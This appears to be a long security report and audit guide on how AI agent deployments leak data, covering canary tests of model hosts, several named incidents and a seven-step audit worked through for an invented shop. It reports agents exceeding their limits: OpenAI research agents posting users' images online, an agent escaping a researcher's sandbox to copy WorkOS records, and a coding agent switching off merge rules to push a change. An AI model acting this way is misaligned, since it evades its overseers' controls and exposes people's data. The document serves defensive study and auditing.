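The findings about links are harder to interpret. Between July and October, a Chinese AI lab's systems opened the secret links in more than half of the prompts researchers sent to its models. They opened about two-thirds of the links in prompts marked "no data collection" or zero data retention, so the settings gave no visible protection. The same systems also opened links in prompts sent to American hosts of the lab's models, which means those hosts were passing data back to the lab.

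Dragos' report did not name the lab. Moore later identified it as MiniMax, according to The News International's *MiniMax data exposure warning* (2026), which relays a Reuters report. Le Monde Informatique's *MiniMax visé par des soupçons d'exposition de données* (2026), also drawing on Reuters, says unidentified parties opened the links.

*Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026) summarises a more innocent explanation that MiniMax published on November 24. Its security monitoring system had extracted links from some forwarded requests, stored them in security logs and automatically opened some of them. According to MiniMax, the system recorded only links and IP addresses, and the company found no sign in the requests it checked that prompts or replies had otherwise reached outsiders. MiniMax turned the system off on the forwarding routes it had confirmed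 and deleted the stored links. Deleting them protects customers but may also have removed evidence that an outside investigator would need.

MiniMax's explanation is plausible, because security software often opens links to check them for malware. But the timing shows that the links were stored first. 송 (2026), in *OpenRouter, 미니맥스 프롬프트를 제3자가 읽은 정황에 ZDR 표시 뗐다*, reports that test links sent to MiniMax models were opened 40 to 130 hours after the prompts. A scanner that checks requests as they arrive would normally open a link within seconds or minutes. MiniMax says that the links went into logs, which fits the delay but is also an admission that part of the prompt stayed in storage despite the customer's setting.

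The researchers found that a program on another company's cloud later tried to download private code repositories mentioned in the prompts, but only when the prompts had gone to this lab's models. This makes it less likely that a router was scanning all its traffic, because repositories in prompts for other models should then have attracted the same attempts. Trying to copy a repository also goes further than checking whether a link is safe.

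People as well as programs handled at least one link. Twenty-four days after the researchers sent one prompt, somebody posted its secret link in a chat on Feishu, a Chinese workplace app. Within two minutes, three desktop computers and three phones in Beijing and Shanghai had opened it. Dragos had disclosed only the link's first eight characters, so the person who posted it must have found the rest in a stored copy. The Hacker News concludes that the copy contained the full prompt, but a log containing only links would also explain this. The people involved may have been employees looking into Dragos' complaint.

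Even an ordinary scanner can do harm by opening a private link, because many file-sharing services let anyone who has the link read the document. The evidence therefore shows that a zero retention setting did not keep links private. It is weaker evidence that outsiders read whole prompts sent to MiniMax.

The table sets out the innocent explanations for each kind of trigger and the observations that can rule them out.

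| Trigger | Possible innocent explanation | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Someone opens a link | A security scanner or search feature opens links automatically | A delay of days, or opening by several people |
| Someone looks up a hostname | Software looks up any site name it finds in text | Later attempts to log in to the server |
| Someone signs in with a key | A security service tests whether exposed keys still work | A search for more credentials or an attempt to add users |
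| Someone types a password by hand | An investigator tests a suspicious log-in | The same person then tries other stolen keys |

One large American provider kept visiting a secret link for more than two months after a single request to its search service. The first visit was expected and not a leak, because a search service has to open links. The later visits show that the provider had kept the link.

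### How OpenRouter and the hosts responded

OpenRouter responded three days after Dragos published. It announced in *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026) that it had removed three providers and withdrawn zero data retention eligibility from 125 endpoints. An endpoint is one provider's service for one model. OpenRouter also notified all customers it thought might be affected, and said the findings showed no breach of its own systems.

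Neither number measures how many providers leaked. The 125 endpoints include some that OpenRouter withdrew only as a precaution. OpenRouter had not named the three removed providers by December 1, and Dragos has not named the three breached hosts, so the two groups may differ.

OpenRouter is now adapting the researchers' method to run such tests continuously. It is also checking network routes for undisclosed forwarding and requires validation before an endpoint can regain eligibility. This improves on relying on each provider's stated policy, although OpenRouter has not yet published results from its own tests.

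The statement links to security notices from three hosts, Novita, Phala and Together AI. *Together AI Says Its Own Coding Agent Leaked Customer Prompts* (Faisal, 2026) describes Together AI's notice, which supports the canary method with evidence from a host. For testing, the company had kept samples of customers' prompts, mainly from four days in June and July, in a private repository. One of its own AI coding agents then published a credential for that repository in public code. An outsider used the credential to download the samples, which included five decoys planted by security researchers. The outsider then tested secrets from the samples, according to TrustList's *Together AI says a leaked credential exposed stored prompt samples*.

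This disclosure matters because a host found the bait in its own stolen data, while most of the evidence comes from Dragos, a company that sells security products. The case also shows why you can't tell from a used canary how a leak happened, because a thief who copies live traffic and a thief who downloads old test samples would both sign in with the same key.

Atlas Cloud, which resells MiniMax models, told users of three of them to treat any secret they had sent as exposed and to revoke any that had leaked. This advice makes sense even if MiniMax recorded only links, as it says, because replacing a key is a minor inconvenience compared with the harm a stolen one can do if left active.

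Rašić concludes more broadly that the zero retention flag expresses a preference that isn't enforced, and that customers should choose the exact hosts they use. He describes the affair as providers breaking their promises rather than as a security breach. That description fits the marketplace sellers but not the three hosts with intruders. Choosing hosts keeps prompts away from unknown sellers, but it would not have protected a customer who chose one of the breached hosts, or an American host that was sending MiniMax requests back to the lab.

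### What a zero retention promise covers

Even an honest provider may keep more data than a customer expects. OpenRouter's documentation page *Zero Data Retention* defines the term as storing no data for any period of time. Elsewhere, OpenRouter defines it as no routine storage after processing, which allows exceptions, such as a copy that a security system makes when something looks unusual.

By default, OpenRouter also lets ordinary self-service accounts use endpoints that keep data for safety purposes, and the zero retention flag on an individual request follows that account setting. Business accounts have the stricter default. A small shop with a self-service account could therefore add the flag to every request and still have its prompts go to a provider that stores some of them. Turning off training in the account settings wouldn't prevent this, because a provider can keep prompts without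 training on them.

Providers keep data partly to detect misuse that may look harmless in a single prompt but would be obvious across many conversations. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reports that Anthropic requires 30 days of retention from business customers who use its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. OpenAI is testing a system that would look for such patterns and send the company only a narrow safety signal. But OpenAI's *our commitment to zero data retention* includes an exception for images flagged as possible child sexual abuse material, which the company keeps for review and legally required reports. These policies are public, so customers can take them into account, which they couldn't do with the link scanner or the undisclosed marketplace.

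*The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026), a paper on securing routers, proposes replacing the router operator's promise with a technical check. The part of the router that handles prompts would run in an *enclave*, an area of the processor that the machine's operator cannot read. Software on the customer's side would check a fingerprint of the enclave's code before sending a prompt, and would send nothing if the fingerprint were wrong. This could stop a router's operator from reading traffic, but the prompt would still go on to a model host, which would need its own protection.

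A fingerprint also can't show that the code is free of flaws. NEAR AI's *Security Incident Report* (2026) describes an attack on a host that offers a confidential mode based on this kind of hardware. The attacker exploited a flaw in SGLang, the open-source program that ran the host's models. On November 8, the attacker could have watched requests on one server as SGLang processed them, including those in confidential mode.

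### A measurement of 428 routers

Routers themselves can also misuse prompts and change the replies. *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* (2026) cites measurements by Liu and colleagues of 428 widely available routers. Nine (2.1%) inserted malicious tool calls into the model's replies, and two used evasion techniques that adapt to the situation. Eighteen (4.2%) misused credentials that passed through them.

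An agent's harness may carry out an inserted tool call as if the model had requested it. If the shop's router added a refund call to a model's reply, the refund tool would receive a request that looked like any other. Permissions as well as data can therefore leak at the provider boundary.

The 4.2% is a minimum for misuse, because every router has to read the prompts it forwards, and one that quietly stored them all would not have triggered a canary. The figure also counts each router equally, however many customers it has, so it does not estimate the share of prompts at risk.

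### What an unused canary proves

Most canaries are never used, and a simple calculation shows how much reassurance that offers. Suppose that each canary has the same chance *t* of being triggered, and that the outcomes are independent. The chance that none of *n* canaries is triggered is then (1 − *t*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *t* at which this much silence would happen only 5% of the time:

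(1 − *t*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *t* ≈ 3/*n*

If the shop plants 300 canaries and nobody touches any of them, the upper bound on the trigger rate is about 3/300, or 1%.

A trigger requires two events, however. Someone has to read the secret, with probability *r*, and then use it, with probability *u*:

*t* = *r* × *u*

The shop mainly wants to know *r*, but the test only puts an upper limit on the product of *r* and *u*. With 300 unused canaries, *r* could be as high as 0.01/*u*.

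| Chance that a reader uses the secret | Highest reading rate compatible with 300 unused canaries | Unused canaries needed to bring that rate down to 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1% | 300 |
| 50% | 2% | 600 |
| 10% | 10% | 3,000 |
| 1% | 100% | 30,000 |

In the last row, every prompt could have had an unauthorised reader without the test ruling it out.

Nobody knows the value of *u*, and it depends on who reads the planted secrets. The October attacker seems to have used nearly every key, since that is presumably how the researchers knew that every request had gone. The seller in France typed some passwords by hand and may have ignored many others. A company that stores prompts to train a model has no reason to sign in to anybody's AWS account, so unused keys are almost no evidence of whether a company stores prompts. A careful thief may also suspect bait and leave the keys alone.

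The assumption of independence can also fail. An attacker who copies everything for a few hours gets all the canaries sent in those hours and none of the others. If the shop sent its 300 canaries on one Tuesday morning and none leaked, it would have evidence about that morning but little about the rest of the month. Sending ten a day for 30 days would test more of the month with the same number of canaries.

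The shop also has to keep watching after it sends the last prompt. Some of the Dragos links were opened after several days, one appeared in a chat after 24 days, and one still attracted visits after two months. A test that ended after a week would have missed some leaked prompts.

Finally, a canary can alert its owner only when using the stolen data leaves a record that the owner can see. A thief could sell Mara's address without signing in to anything, leaving no such record. The shop can therefore use canaries to test the route her address takes, but not to find out whether someone has already copied it.

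## Incident reports, usage records and surveys

Incident reports show what has gone wrong in real use. Four cases from 2025 and 2026 are documented well enough to compare.

| Incident | Boundary | Kind of audit gap | How it came to light | How long it was open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asana's tool server could show one customer's data to another (June 2025) | Tool | Unverified promise | Asana found the bug | About five weeks |
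| Attackers used access tokens stolen from Salesloft Drift (August 2025) | Identity | Unverified identity | Salesloft Drift announced it | Until someone revoked each token |
| OpenAI's agents posted ChatGPT users' images online (disclosed September 2026) | Exit | Boundary missing from the inventory | OpenAI reviewed past agent activity | Unknown, but before August 2026 |
| An outside agent copied records from a WorkOS sales tool (October 2026) | Entry | Unreviewed default permission | An employee noticed heavy use of a connected system | At least five days |

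### Failures at two tool servers

Asana, which makes project management software, released an MCP server on May 1, 2025, to let customers query their work from other AI applications. On June 4 it found a bug that could have shown one organisation's data to users in another. The bug appears to date from the first release, according to the security company UpGuard (2025). Customers had relied on an unverified promise that Asana would keep organisations' data separate. The cause inside Asana is less clear because its incident report doesn't explain the coding error, as Lyons noted in The Register.

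Asana estimated that the bug affected about 1,000 customers, according to Security Boulevard's *SaaS Security Alert* (2025). That figure probably counts every customer at risk, since UpGuard reports that Asana notified every customer with a user of the server. There was no sign that anyone had exploited the bug or looked at another organisation's data. But 12 days after finding the bug, Asana asked customers to search what they had retrieved and delete anything that wasn't theirs, so some of the evidence was in its customers' systems.

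An attacker exploited a flaw in a tool server at Mittwald, a German web host whose customers could manage their accounts through AI assistants. The attacker read the session tokens of customers who used the server and compromised 56 customer projects, according to *MCP Security Best Practices After the Mittwald Breach* (David, 2026). A session token shows that a user has already logged in, so anyone who steals one doesn't need the password.

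### Stolen access tokens

Drift is an AI chat tool that many companies had connected to Salesforce, Google Workspace and other services. Okta's *The Salesloft incident* (2025) describes how attackers stole the OAuth tokens behind these connections and used them to copy data. They took data from hundreds of companies' Salesforce systems, according to Markovic's *AI agents inherit employee access, and nobody's watching how they use it* (2026). Each token proved that a customer had authorised Drift, but not that Drift was using it.

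Salesloft Drift disclosed the theft on August 26, 2025. The software company Elastic used Drift, so it checked whether it was affected even though it had received no notice. Its Salesforce data was safe, but one of its email accounts had been exposed. A count of notified companies would have left Elastic out.

The attackers who stole the Drift tokens also tried to use them to reach Okta's customer records, but failed. Okta's *First Drift, now Gainsight* credits the company's own controls, though Okta sells identity software and so has an interest in that explanation. From late October 2025, attackers stole and reused tokens from Gainsight, another business application. In June 2026 the sales intelligence platform Klue detected a similar breach, according to the *Cybersecurity Alert* from FINRA, which oversees US brokerage firms. Three such thefts in under a year suggest that the weakness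 lies more in tokens that work for whoever holds them than in any one vendor.

### User images that OpenAI's agents posted

On September 25, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that agents in its research environment had sent training and evaluation data to outside services. Most of the data did not come from users, but in 53 instances the agents took images that people had put into ChatGPT and posted them on image-hosting sites (Mills, 2026, *OpenAI agents posted user images online, disclose dozens of third party incidents*). The links were not publicly listed, which makes an image harder to find but doesn't restrict who can open it. OpenAI has had most of the images removed.

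According to Oduah's AFP report, *OpenAI admits AI agents posted ChatGPT users' images online in error* (2026), the agents did this without the company's knowledge. The image hosts were therefore an exit missing from OpenAI's inventory. Oduah writes that the users had authorised OpenAI to use their data to improve its models, while Mills writes that they had not opted out, which is weaker consent. In either case, permission to train a model on a picture does not cover posting it online. Business customers' data was not at risk unless an administrator had opted in to training.

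OpenAI had put the images through a privacy filter and says it can no longer link them to the people who uploaded them, so it presumably can't notify those users. These measures offer less protection if the pictures show recognisable people, and OpenAI didn't answer when AFP asked whether they did.

The number of known instances may rise because OpenAI is reviewing past agent activity. According to *OpenAI Says Misaligned Models Breached Third Parties, Notifies Dozens* (2026), a news summary of the company's statement, OpenAI is working backward month by month from its agents' July attack on Hugging Face and expects the review to take months. The transfers it has found happened before it strengthened the security of its research environment in August, but it has not said when they began.

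Agents have also published material from ordinary office work. *AI agents leak 13K screenshots from 343 tech firms* (Corvin, 2026) reports that AI coding agents put more than 13,000 screenshots from 343 technology companies in public code repositories. The images exposed customer records and unreleased features.

### A neglected sales tool at WorkOS

WorkOS sells login and access-control software. Its sales staff used an internal tool that combined customer records with summaries of sales calls, support discussions and Slack conversations. On October 25, 2026, a security researcher's AI agent left its test environment and gained access to this tool. Five days later, the agent copied records in bulk.

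WorkOS's *Update for October 30th, 2026 Data Security Incident* (2026) lists four missing controls. Anyone on the internet could reach the sales tool, which accepted a predictable credential meant for developers' own machines. The tool also didn't limit how fast a caller could retrieve records, and the company's monitoring didn't detect the activity in time. WorkOS had moved most of its internal tools to a platform with stronger safeguards, but not this one. The sales tool was not an AI agent, so the case shows what can happen to an ordinary neglected system once other people's agents can find it.

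The five days are counted from the first confirmed access, and the tool may have been exposed for much longer. WorkOS noticed only after the copying had finished, when an employee saw unusually high use of a connected system. A slower agent might have gone unnoticed.

WorkOS's understanding of who was responsible also changed within days. On November 2, its *October 30th, 2026 Data Security Incident* (2026) discussed the case alongside the growing use of AI agents in real attacks. The researcher then came forward, and WorkOS and an outside forensics firm confirmed the researcher's account by matching the evidence to the company's logs. WorkOS had not identified the agent's owner from those logs. It relies on the researcher's word for the claim that nobody else received the data.

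WorkOS has since blocked internet access to all its internally developed tools and begun regularly testing its public systems with the same attack software, according to Bot Mutiny's *WorkOS Says AI Agent Escaped Researcher's Sandbox and Pulled Customer Records* (2026).

### Usage records from two security vendors

Companies that monitor agents can count risky arrangements before they cause an incident. Nudge Security and Pluto Security published such counts in late 2026. Their data come from their own customers, who are not a random sample of businesses, and both companies sell products for the problems they describe.

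Nudge Security used anonymised data from its customers' systems. Among organisations with at least one agent, the median had seven, and about 44% had more than ten. Some agents have their own accounts, but Markovic reports that many use the access of the employee who built them. If the manager of the kitchenware shop built an agent this way to write weekly summaries, it could read staff wages and supplier prices. According to Nudge, the customer's logs attribute such an agent's actions to the employee. The agent may also keep its access after its creator changes jobs within the company.

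This is both an unreviewed default permission and an unusable record. Ordinary network controls are unlikely to reveal it, because the data passes between cloud services without crossing the company's network.

Pluto Security analysed its customers' conversations with AI tools in September and October 2026. Its software produced 74,037 findings rated medium risk or higher. Of these, 55% were tool misuse, in which an agent uses its legitimate tools in a way that endangers data or systems (Zorz, 2026, *Most risky AI agent behavior needs no attacker*). In one case, a project's rules blocked a coding agent from merging a change, so the agent switched the rules off, merged the change and switched them back on. Prompt injection used to hijack an agent's goal accounted for under 1% of findings.

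These are shares of findings, not of conversations, and Pluto's own software assigned the ratings. Another of its figures sounds more alarming than it is. In 94% of organisations with heavy agent use, at least one session ran with permission prompts switched off. "Heavy" means at least 1,000 sessions a month, so even a rare practice would show up almost everywhere. If each session independently had the same chance *p* of running without prompts, then in 1,000 sessions

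1 − (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰⁰ = 0.94, which gives *p* ≈ 0.0028

Three sessions in a thousand would therefore be enough to produce the 94%. The true share could be much higher, but there is no way to tell from this figure.

Pluto also reports that an agent had deleted a folder and its contents on 47% of the machines that triggered a critical alert. Pluto has not confirmed these cases as attacks, and developers often delete whole folders for harmless reasons, such as clearing old build files.

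The comparison between types of work is more useful. Pluto rated 10.2% of sessions that produced code as medium risk or higher, compared with 10.6% of sessions that created automations or agents and only 3.2% of sessions that produced other things, such as documents. Because Pluto rated all three groups, a general tendency to over-report would not by itself explain the difference.

*A missing config file triggered an AI agent to leak passwords* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes a single case in which a coding assistant leaked live passwords during a routine code review. The assistant could not find its configuration file, so it read all the computer's environment variables, where programs often keep credentials. According to the article, the assistant admitted the leak, but an agent's account of its own conduct is weak evidence without a trace to confirm it. TechRadar tags the article with a product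 from the security company NordLayer, so this case may come from a vendor too.

### Whether incidents match the research

Incidents have occurred at all six boundaries. Attackers exploited a vendor of Warp, a programming environment built around agents, and exposed agent logs. Warp's chief executive estimated that this may have affected about 1% of users, according to a BleepingComputer report that Bot Mutiny summarises. At the provider boundary, Notion has warned customers about the incident at Fireworks AI.

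| Boundary | What researchers found | What went wrong in use |
|---|---|---|
| Entry | ServiceNow accepted an email address as proof of identity; OpenClaw control panels were open to the internet | WorkOS's sales tool |
| Identity | Vertex AI's default account could read every storage bucket in a project | Tokens stolen from Drift, Gainsight and Klue |
| Tool | Many public tool servers required no credential | Asana's and Mittwald's servers |
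| Internal | Agents overshared in most of AgentLeak's runs | Warp's agent logs |
| Exit | Planted text could make Copilot and Agentforce send data out | OpenAI's images; screenshots in public repositories |
| Provider | Planted secrets exposed three breached model hosts | The Fireworks AI breach |

The larger difference is in the causes. Much agent security research studies attacks on what the model reads, but accounts of the four main incidents describe a coding error, stolen tokens, agents acting on their own, and a weak credential. Pluto's figure for prompt injection supports this, as do user reports about OpenClaw, in which access control problems were about twice as common as injection. Because these sources have different biases, their agreement is some evidence for the pattern. Scans of tool servers and tests of default permissions have come closer to predicting the known incidents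 than demonstrations of prompt injection.

But prompt injection may be more common than these records suggest. An agent that follows a planted instruction uses its ordinary tools, so a monitor could classify the result as tool misuse. In ForcedLeak, data sent to an approved domain would have raised no alert. Research may also have prevented some incidents, since vendors fixed several of the demonstrated flaws before anyone was known to have exploited them. The evidence supports only the conclusion that ordinary access failures have caused more of the known harm than prompt injection has.

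The internal boundary shows a similar mismatch. Experiments found most leaks in messages between agents, yet the Warp case became an incident only when someone broke in. Oversharing inside one system may usually do little harm, or the harm may go unnoticed because customers don't see those messages and outsiders don't report them. The Warp case supports El Yagoubi and colleagues' practical argument that stored messages become dangerous when an attacker reaches them.

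Experiments on ordinary tasks match the incidents more closely. In these experiments, agents disclosed private information without any attacker, as happened with OpenAI's images and the screenshots. The experiments did not measure how often agents publish files on outside websites.

### How leaks get into the record

OpenAI could look for old leaks because it had records of what its agents had done. A company without such records would have found no images to disclose, so poor record-keeping can make a platform look safe. A rise in reported incidents might likewise mean that companies are keeping better records.

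Companies also decide how to describe their own failures. WorkOS's bulletins, for example, don't give the number of customers affected. A statement that there is no evidence of misuse is only as reliable as the logs behind it. News coverage is also biased towards well-known companies. AFP and Axios both covered OpenAI's 53 images, but would be less likely to report the same leak at a small firm.

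Opinion surveys measure what managers believe about their agents, and those beliefs can be mistaken. For example, a manager whose logs attribute an agent's actions to an employee could honestly say in a survey that the company has no agents with access to customer data. Nudge's and Pluto's data avoid this problem because they come from software that observes agents directly, although both vendors have an interest in the results.

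## How to audit a deployment step by step

An organisation can test its own deployment rather than rely on its managers' beliefs about its agents. The seven steps here adapt methods that researchers and security companies have used on other people's systems, and are not an official standard. The kitchenware shop is the worked example. Its results are invented, so they show how the procedure works but not how much it would find elsewhere.

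### Preparing the test

The shop tests with three invented customers, Test A, Test B and Test C, whose records contain unique strings that are easy to search for. It runs refund tests in the payment company's test mode, where no money moves, and uses only its own servers to receive test data. The shop can test its own settings freely, but its contracts may restrict tests of the router or the payment company, and it has no right to probe the courier's website.

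The auditor records the versions of the model and tools, along with the settings, and writes down the correct result of each test before running it. An auditor who decides what the agent should have disclosed only after seeing the result may be tempted to accept that result.

### Step 1: List everything twice

One person uses the configuration files to list the agents, credentials, tools, exits and providers. Another person, without seeing that list, makes their own from network logs and invoices. Each entry is a *crossing*, a single connection through which data or authority passes between two parties.

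| Where the crossing appears | Crossings |
|---|---|
| Both lists (8) | Website chat, staff chat channel, customer database, payment company, email service, courier's pages, router, hosted trace store |
| Configuration only (4) | Hand-off to the helper agent, memory store, returns manual, backup key for a second model provider |
| Network logs and invoices only (2) | Web search service, error-reporting service |

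A developer had added web search by hand on the live server, so it isn't in any configuration file. The error-reporting service came with the agent software and receives details of every crash. The backup key has never been used, but if the router failed, prompts would go to a provider that nobody has approved.

Neither list covers what happens inside other companies' systems. *Radio With No Radar* (The Hacker News, 2026) points out that an agent running inside Salesforce or Slack sends nothing through the gateway that inspects the customer's agent traffic. The article reads like a pitch for a different kind of monitoring product, but its point also applies to network logs. The auditor should therefore also export the list of agents from each platform's administration page. In a PwC article, *Where agentic AI breaks enterprise controls and how to close the gap*, Acciarri and Sullivan (2026)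 add that business staff may have built agents that the IT department does not know about.

### Step 2: Compare permissions granted with permissions used

The shop's service account has eleven permissions on the customer database. In 90 days of query logs, the agent used four of them: reading orders, reading addresses, reading payment history and saving notes. The seven unused permissions include deleting orders, which the account got from a predefined role. The shop suspends all seven for a month before removing them, in case a rare job needs one.

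The auditor makes this comparison for each agent as well as for each account. PointGuard AI's *OWASP ASI03*, a security vendor's summary of a risk on a widely used list, describes a powerful agent that gives a narrow helper its full access. The shop has this problem because its support agent passes the database credential to the helper with every delivery question, although the helper needs only a tracking number.

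A permission the agent uses can still be too broad. The log of permissions used would look the same whether the agent read one customer's rows or everyone's, so the auditor also has to check which rows each query returned.

The auditor also records where each API key is stored and when it expires. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a blog post from August 2026, points out that a fixed key does not prove who is presenting it, and that such keys are often left unprotected in configuration files and logs. The shop's payment key never expires, and a developer has a copy on a laptop.

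### Step 3: Send the same request from different accounts

The auditor asks where order 1001 is, and for its delivery details. The order belongs to Test A.

| Who asks | Correct result | Agent's answer | Rows the database returned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test A, signed in | Status and address | Status and address | Test A's |
| Test B, signed in | Refusal | Refusal | Test A's |
| Visitor, not signed in | Request to sign in | Status and address | Test A's |
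| Clerk, in the staff channel | Status only | Status and address | Test A's |

The visitor's identity was not verified, since an order number was enough to open the account. The check on the clerk's request was one-sided, because the clerk is allowed to read addresses but the warehouse contractor in the same channel is not.

The database had already returned Test A's row before Test B's refusal, which is another fault even though the refusal looks correct. The address therefore went to the router and the model host in the prompt, and only the model's refusal kept it out of the answer.

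The shop sends each request 20 times because the model's behaviour varies. Even if all 20 results are correct, the failure rate could still be as high as about 14%, by the same calculation as for unused canaries. The shop also runs Test B's conversation after Test A's without clearing the memory, to see whether any of Test A's unique strings reappear.

If every account receives too much data, comparing the accounts' answers will reveal no difference. The auditor can catch this only by checking each answer against the expected result written down beforehand.

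### Step 4: Test each exit from inside the agent's runtime

The auditor runs a small program in the *runtime*, the environment in which the agent's tools run. The program tries to send a harmless marked string to the shop's own receiving server by each route. It has to run there because an office computer may be subject to different network rules. To test the routes through chat, the auditor has the agent post a link and an image.

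| Exit | Result |
|---|---|
| Web request to an unapproved site | Blocked |
| Name lookup for an unapproved site | String arrived |
| Image in a website chat reply | Not loaded |
| Link in the staff channel | String arrived when the chat service fetched a preview |
| Email to an outside address | String arrived |
| Reason field of a test refund | Payment company accepted the string |

The auditor watches the receiving end instead of relying on the platform's messages, because Salesforce's Agentforce sometimes reported a block after the data had left. The name lookup is an example of an unverified promise, because the hosting company had promised to block all unapproved traffic. The refund result is an example of a one-sided check, because the payment company should receive only an order number and an amount. Name lookups and link previews were not on the lists from step 1, so the shop now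 knows of 16 crossings.

Most of these tests do not involve the model, so they give the same result each time and take only minutes to repeat. They show which exits are open but not how often an agent would send private data through them.

### Step 5: Plant one canary at each boundary

Test C never contacts the shop, so no conversation should load that customer's record or notes. This makes Test C a good place for several canaries.

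| Boundary | Canary | What its use would show |
|---|---|---|
| Entry | An order number that appears only on Test C's account page | Someone has seen inside the account |
| Identity | A key to an empty cloud account, kept beside the service account's credentials | Someone has read the credential store |
| Tool | An email address given only to the payment company | The payment company passed it on, or someone took it |
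| Internal | A second key, in a stored note about Test C | Someone has read the note or a copy of it |
| Exit | A private link in Test C's database record | The record has left the platform |
| Provider | A third key, in a single prompt sent through the router | Someone read the prompt after it left the shop |

Nine days later, the error-reporting company's security scanner, which tests whether exposed keys still work, tries the key from the stored note. A nightly job that tidies the agent's memory had crashed, and the crash report included the notes the job was reading. The scanner is harmless, but customers' notes have been going to a company that the shop's configuration doesn't list.

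An alarm also needs testing. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), joint guidance from the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA, includes validating the monitors that watch agents. The shop can do this by triggering a spare canary and checking that a warning arrives.

One canary per boundary can raise an alarm but cannot measure how often data leaks. The shop should leave the canaries in place for at least two months.

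### Step 6: Match the agent, tool and network logs

The platform gives each agent run a number and attaches it to every tool call, so the agent's log and the tool's log share an identifier. Acciarri and Sullivan recommend such identifiers for tracing transactions across systems. Network logs rarely contain a run number, so the auditor matches those entries by time and destination. Starting with a day of test traffic is easiest because the auditor knows what should have happened.

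| Agent log | Tool log | Network log | Likely meaning | Example at the shop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | A recorded crossing | A test refund |
| No | Yes | No | Someone used the tool's credential from elsewhere | A refund that the developer tried from a laptop |
| No | No | Yes | Software sent something that no agent requested | The nightly crash report |
| Yes | No | Yes | The shop has no log from the tool | A web search |
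| Yes | No | No | The call failed, or the model made up the result | A tracking check that never happened |

An unmatched entry may indicate an unrecorded crossing, but some mismatches are harmless. For example, two clocks may be out of sync, or the agent may reuse a saved answer without making a new call.

A complete match does not show that the action was right. A refund call that includes Mara's address can still appear correctly in all three logs. Acciarri and Sullivan describe an unnamed technology company whose agents handled sales, accounts, purchasing and pay on separate platforms. Every access review passed, but after nine months an internal audit found 87 deals in which the sales commission exceeded the margin, because no one had reviewed the whole chain of actions. PwC advises companies on such controls, and the example has too little detail to check, but it illustrates why an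 auditor must also read the contents of a sample of calls. A live auditor like AgentPrivArena's could check more calls, although it would miss some facts.

The auditor also picks ten refunds at random and tries to work out who requested each one. This test is adapted from a question that Acciarri and Sullivan put to companies. At the shop, seven refunds lead back to a signed-in customer. The other three lead only to the service account, so the auditor can't use those records to decide whether the refunds were legitimate.

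### Step 7: Repeat after every change

After changing the model, the shop repeats step 3, because the new model's output may include information that the old one's did not. After adding a tool, the shop repeats the inventory, permission check and exit test, then checks that the tool's calls appear in the logs. After a software update, the shop compares all settings and permissions with the saved copy, since an update can turn on a feature that nobody requested.

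Suppliers do not announce every change, and a router may start using a different host overnight, so the shop also repeats the whole audit every three months. Acciarri and Sullivan recommend continuous monitoring because agents can behave differently when their inputs change.

### What each step finds, misses and costs

The costs in this table are rough guesses for a deployment of the shop's size, in working days for one person.

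| Step | Kinds of audit gap it finds | What it misses | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. List everything twice | Boundary missing from the inventory | Crossings inside other companies' systems | 2 days |
| 2. Compare permissions | Unreviewed default permission | Permissions that the agent uses but that are too broad | 1 day, then a month's wait |
| 3. Change the account | Unverified identity; one-sided check | Leaks in requests that nobody tried | 2 days, then an hour per repeat |
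| 4. Test the exits | One-sided check; missing boundary; unverified promise about blocking | Unnecessary data sent to an approved recipient | 2 days, then minutes per repeat |
| 5. Plant canaries | Unverified promise; sometimes a missing boundary | Readers who never use what they read | 1 day, then two months' wait |
| 6. Match the logs | Unusable record; missing boundary | Wrong content in a properly recorded call | 3 to 5 days, more without shared run numbers |
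| 7. Repeat | Any gap that a change opens | Unannounced changes between audits | Half a day per change |

A team with only one week should do steps 1 to 3, because ordinary access failures have caused more known harm than prompt injection. A team that writes its own tools should also run a code scanner, which can find faults that none of these steps would trigger.

### Estimating how many crossings remain unfound

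The two lists from step 1 also allow a rough estimate of how many crossings both missed. Biologists developed the method, *capture-recapture*, to count animals. They mark and release some, then check how many of a second catch have marks. The review *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research* reports that the method was introduced to software inspection in 1992. In an inspection, the faults one reviewer found count as marked, and the researcher checks how many of them another reviewer also found.

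At the shop, the configuration list has 12 crossings, the list from network logs and invoices has 10, and 8 are on both. If the two methods work independently, the second should find the same share of the first method's crossings as it finds of all *N* crossings:

8/12 = 10/*N*, which gives *N* = (12 × 10)/8 = 15

The lists contain 12 + 10 − 8 = 14 different crossings, so the estimate is that about one remains unfound.

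That is too low when the methods share blind spots. Suppose that 20 crossings exist. Two independent methods that found 12 and 10 would be expected to have

(12 × 10)/20 = 6

in common, and the formula would correctly give 20. But some crossings are easy for both methods to find, such as a busy connection that also has its own line in a settings file. Others are hard for both, such as a link preview on the chat company's servers. Both methods then tend to find the same easy crossings, which raises the overlap from 6 to 8 and lowers the estimate from 20 to 15. The formula cannot distinguish two thorough searches from two searches that looked in the same places.

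The shop's estimate was too low by one, because step 4 found two crossings that were on neither list, bringing the total to 16. *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections* (Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam) reports that the method underestimates remaining faults because software inspections do not fully meet its assumptions. The paper improves the estimates with a correction based on experience, which a shop doing its first audit does not have. *A Comprehensive Evaluation* (Briand, El-Emam and colleagues, 2001) notes that few studies had compared such predictions with the actual number of remaining defects.

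Using methods that cover different places causes the opposite error. The hand-off to the helper, the memory store and the returns manual produce no outside traffic or invoices, so the second list could not have included them. Without those three, the configuration list has 9 crossings and the overlap is still 8, so the estimate becomes (9 × 10)/8 = 11.25. With 11 crossings already known, that leaves almost nothing to find, yet step 4 turned up two more.

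Planting known faults avoids some of these problems. *Estimating the Number of Defects in Source Code* (2022), a blog post, gives an example in which developers add 15 defects to a program. Testing then finds 35 defects, including 6 of the planted ones. The formula gives (15 × 35)/6, or about 88 defects in total, of which about 53 remain. Nine of those are planted, so about 44 are unknown.

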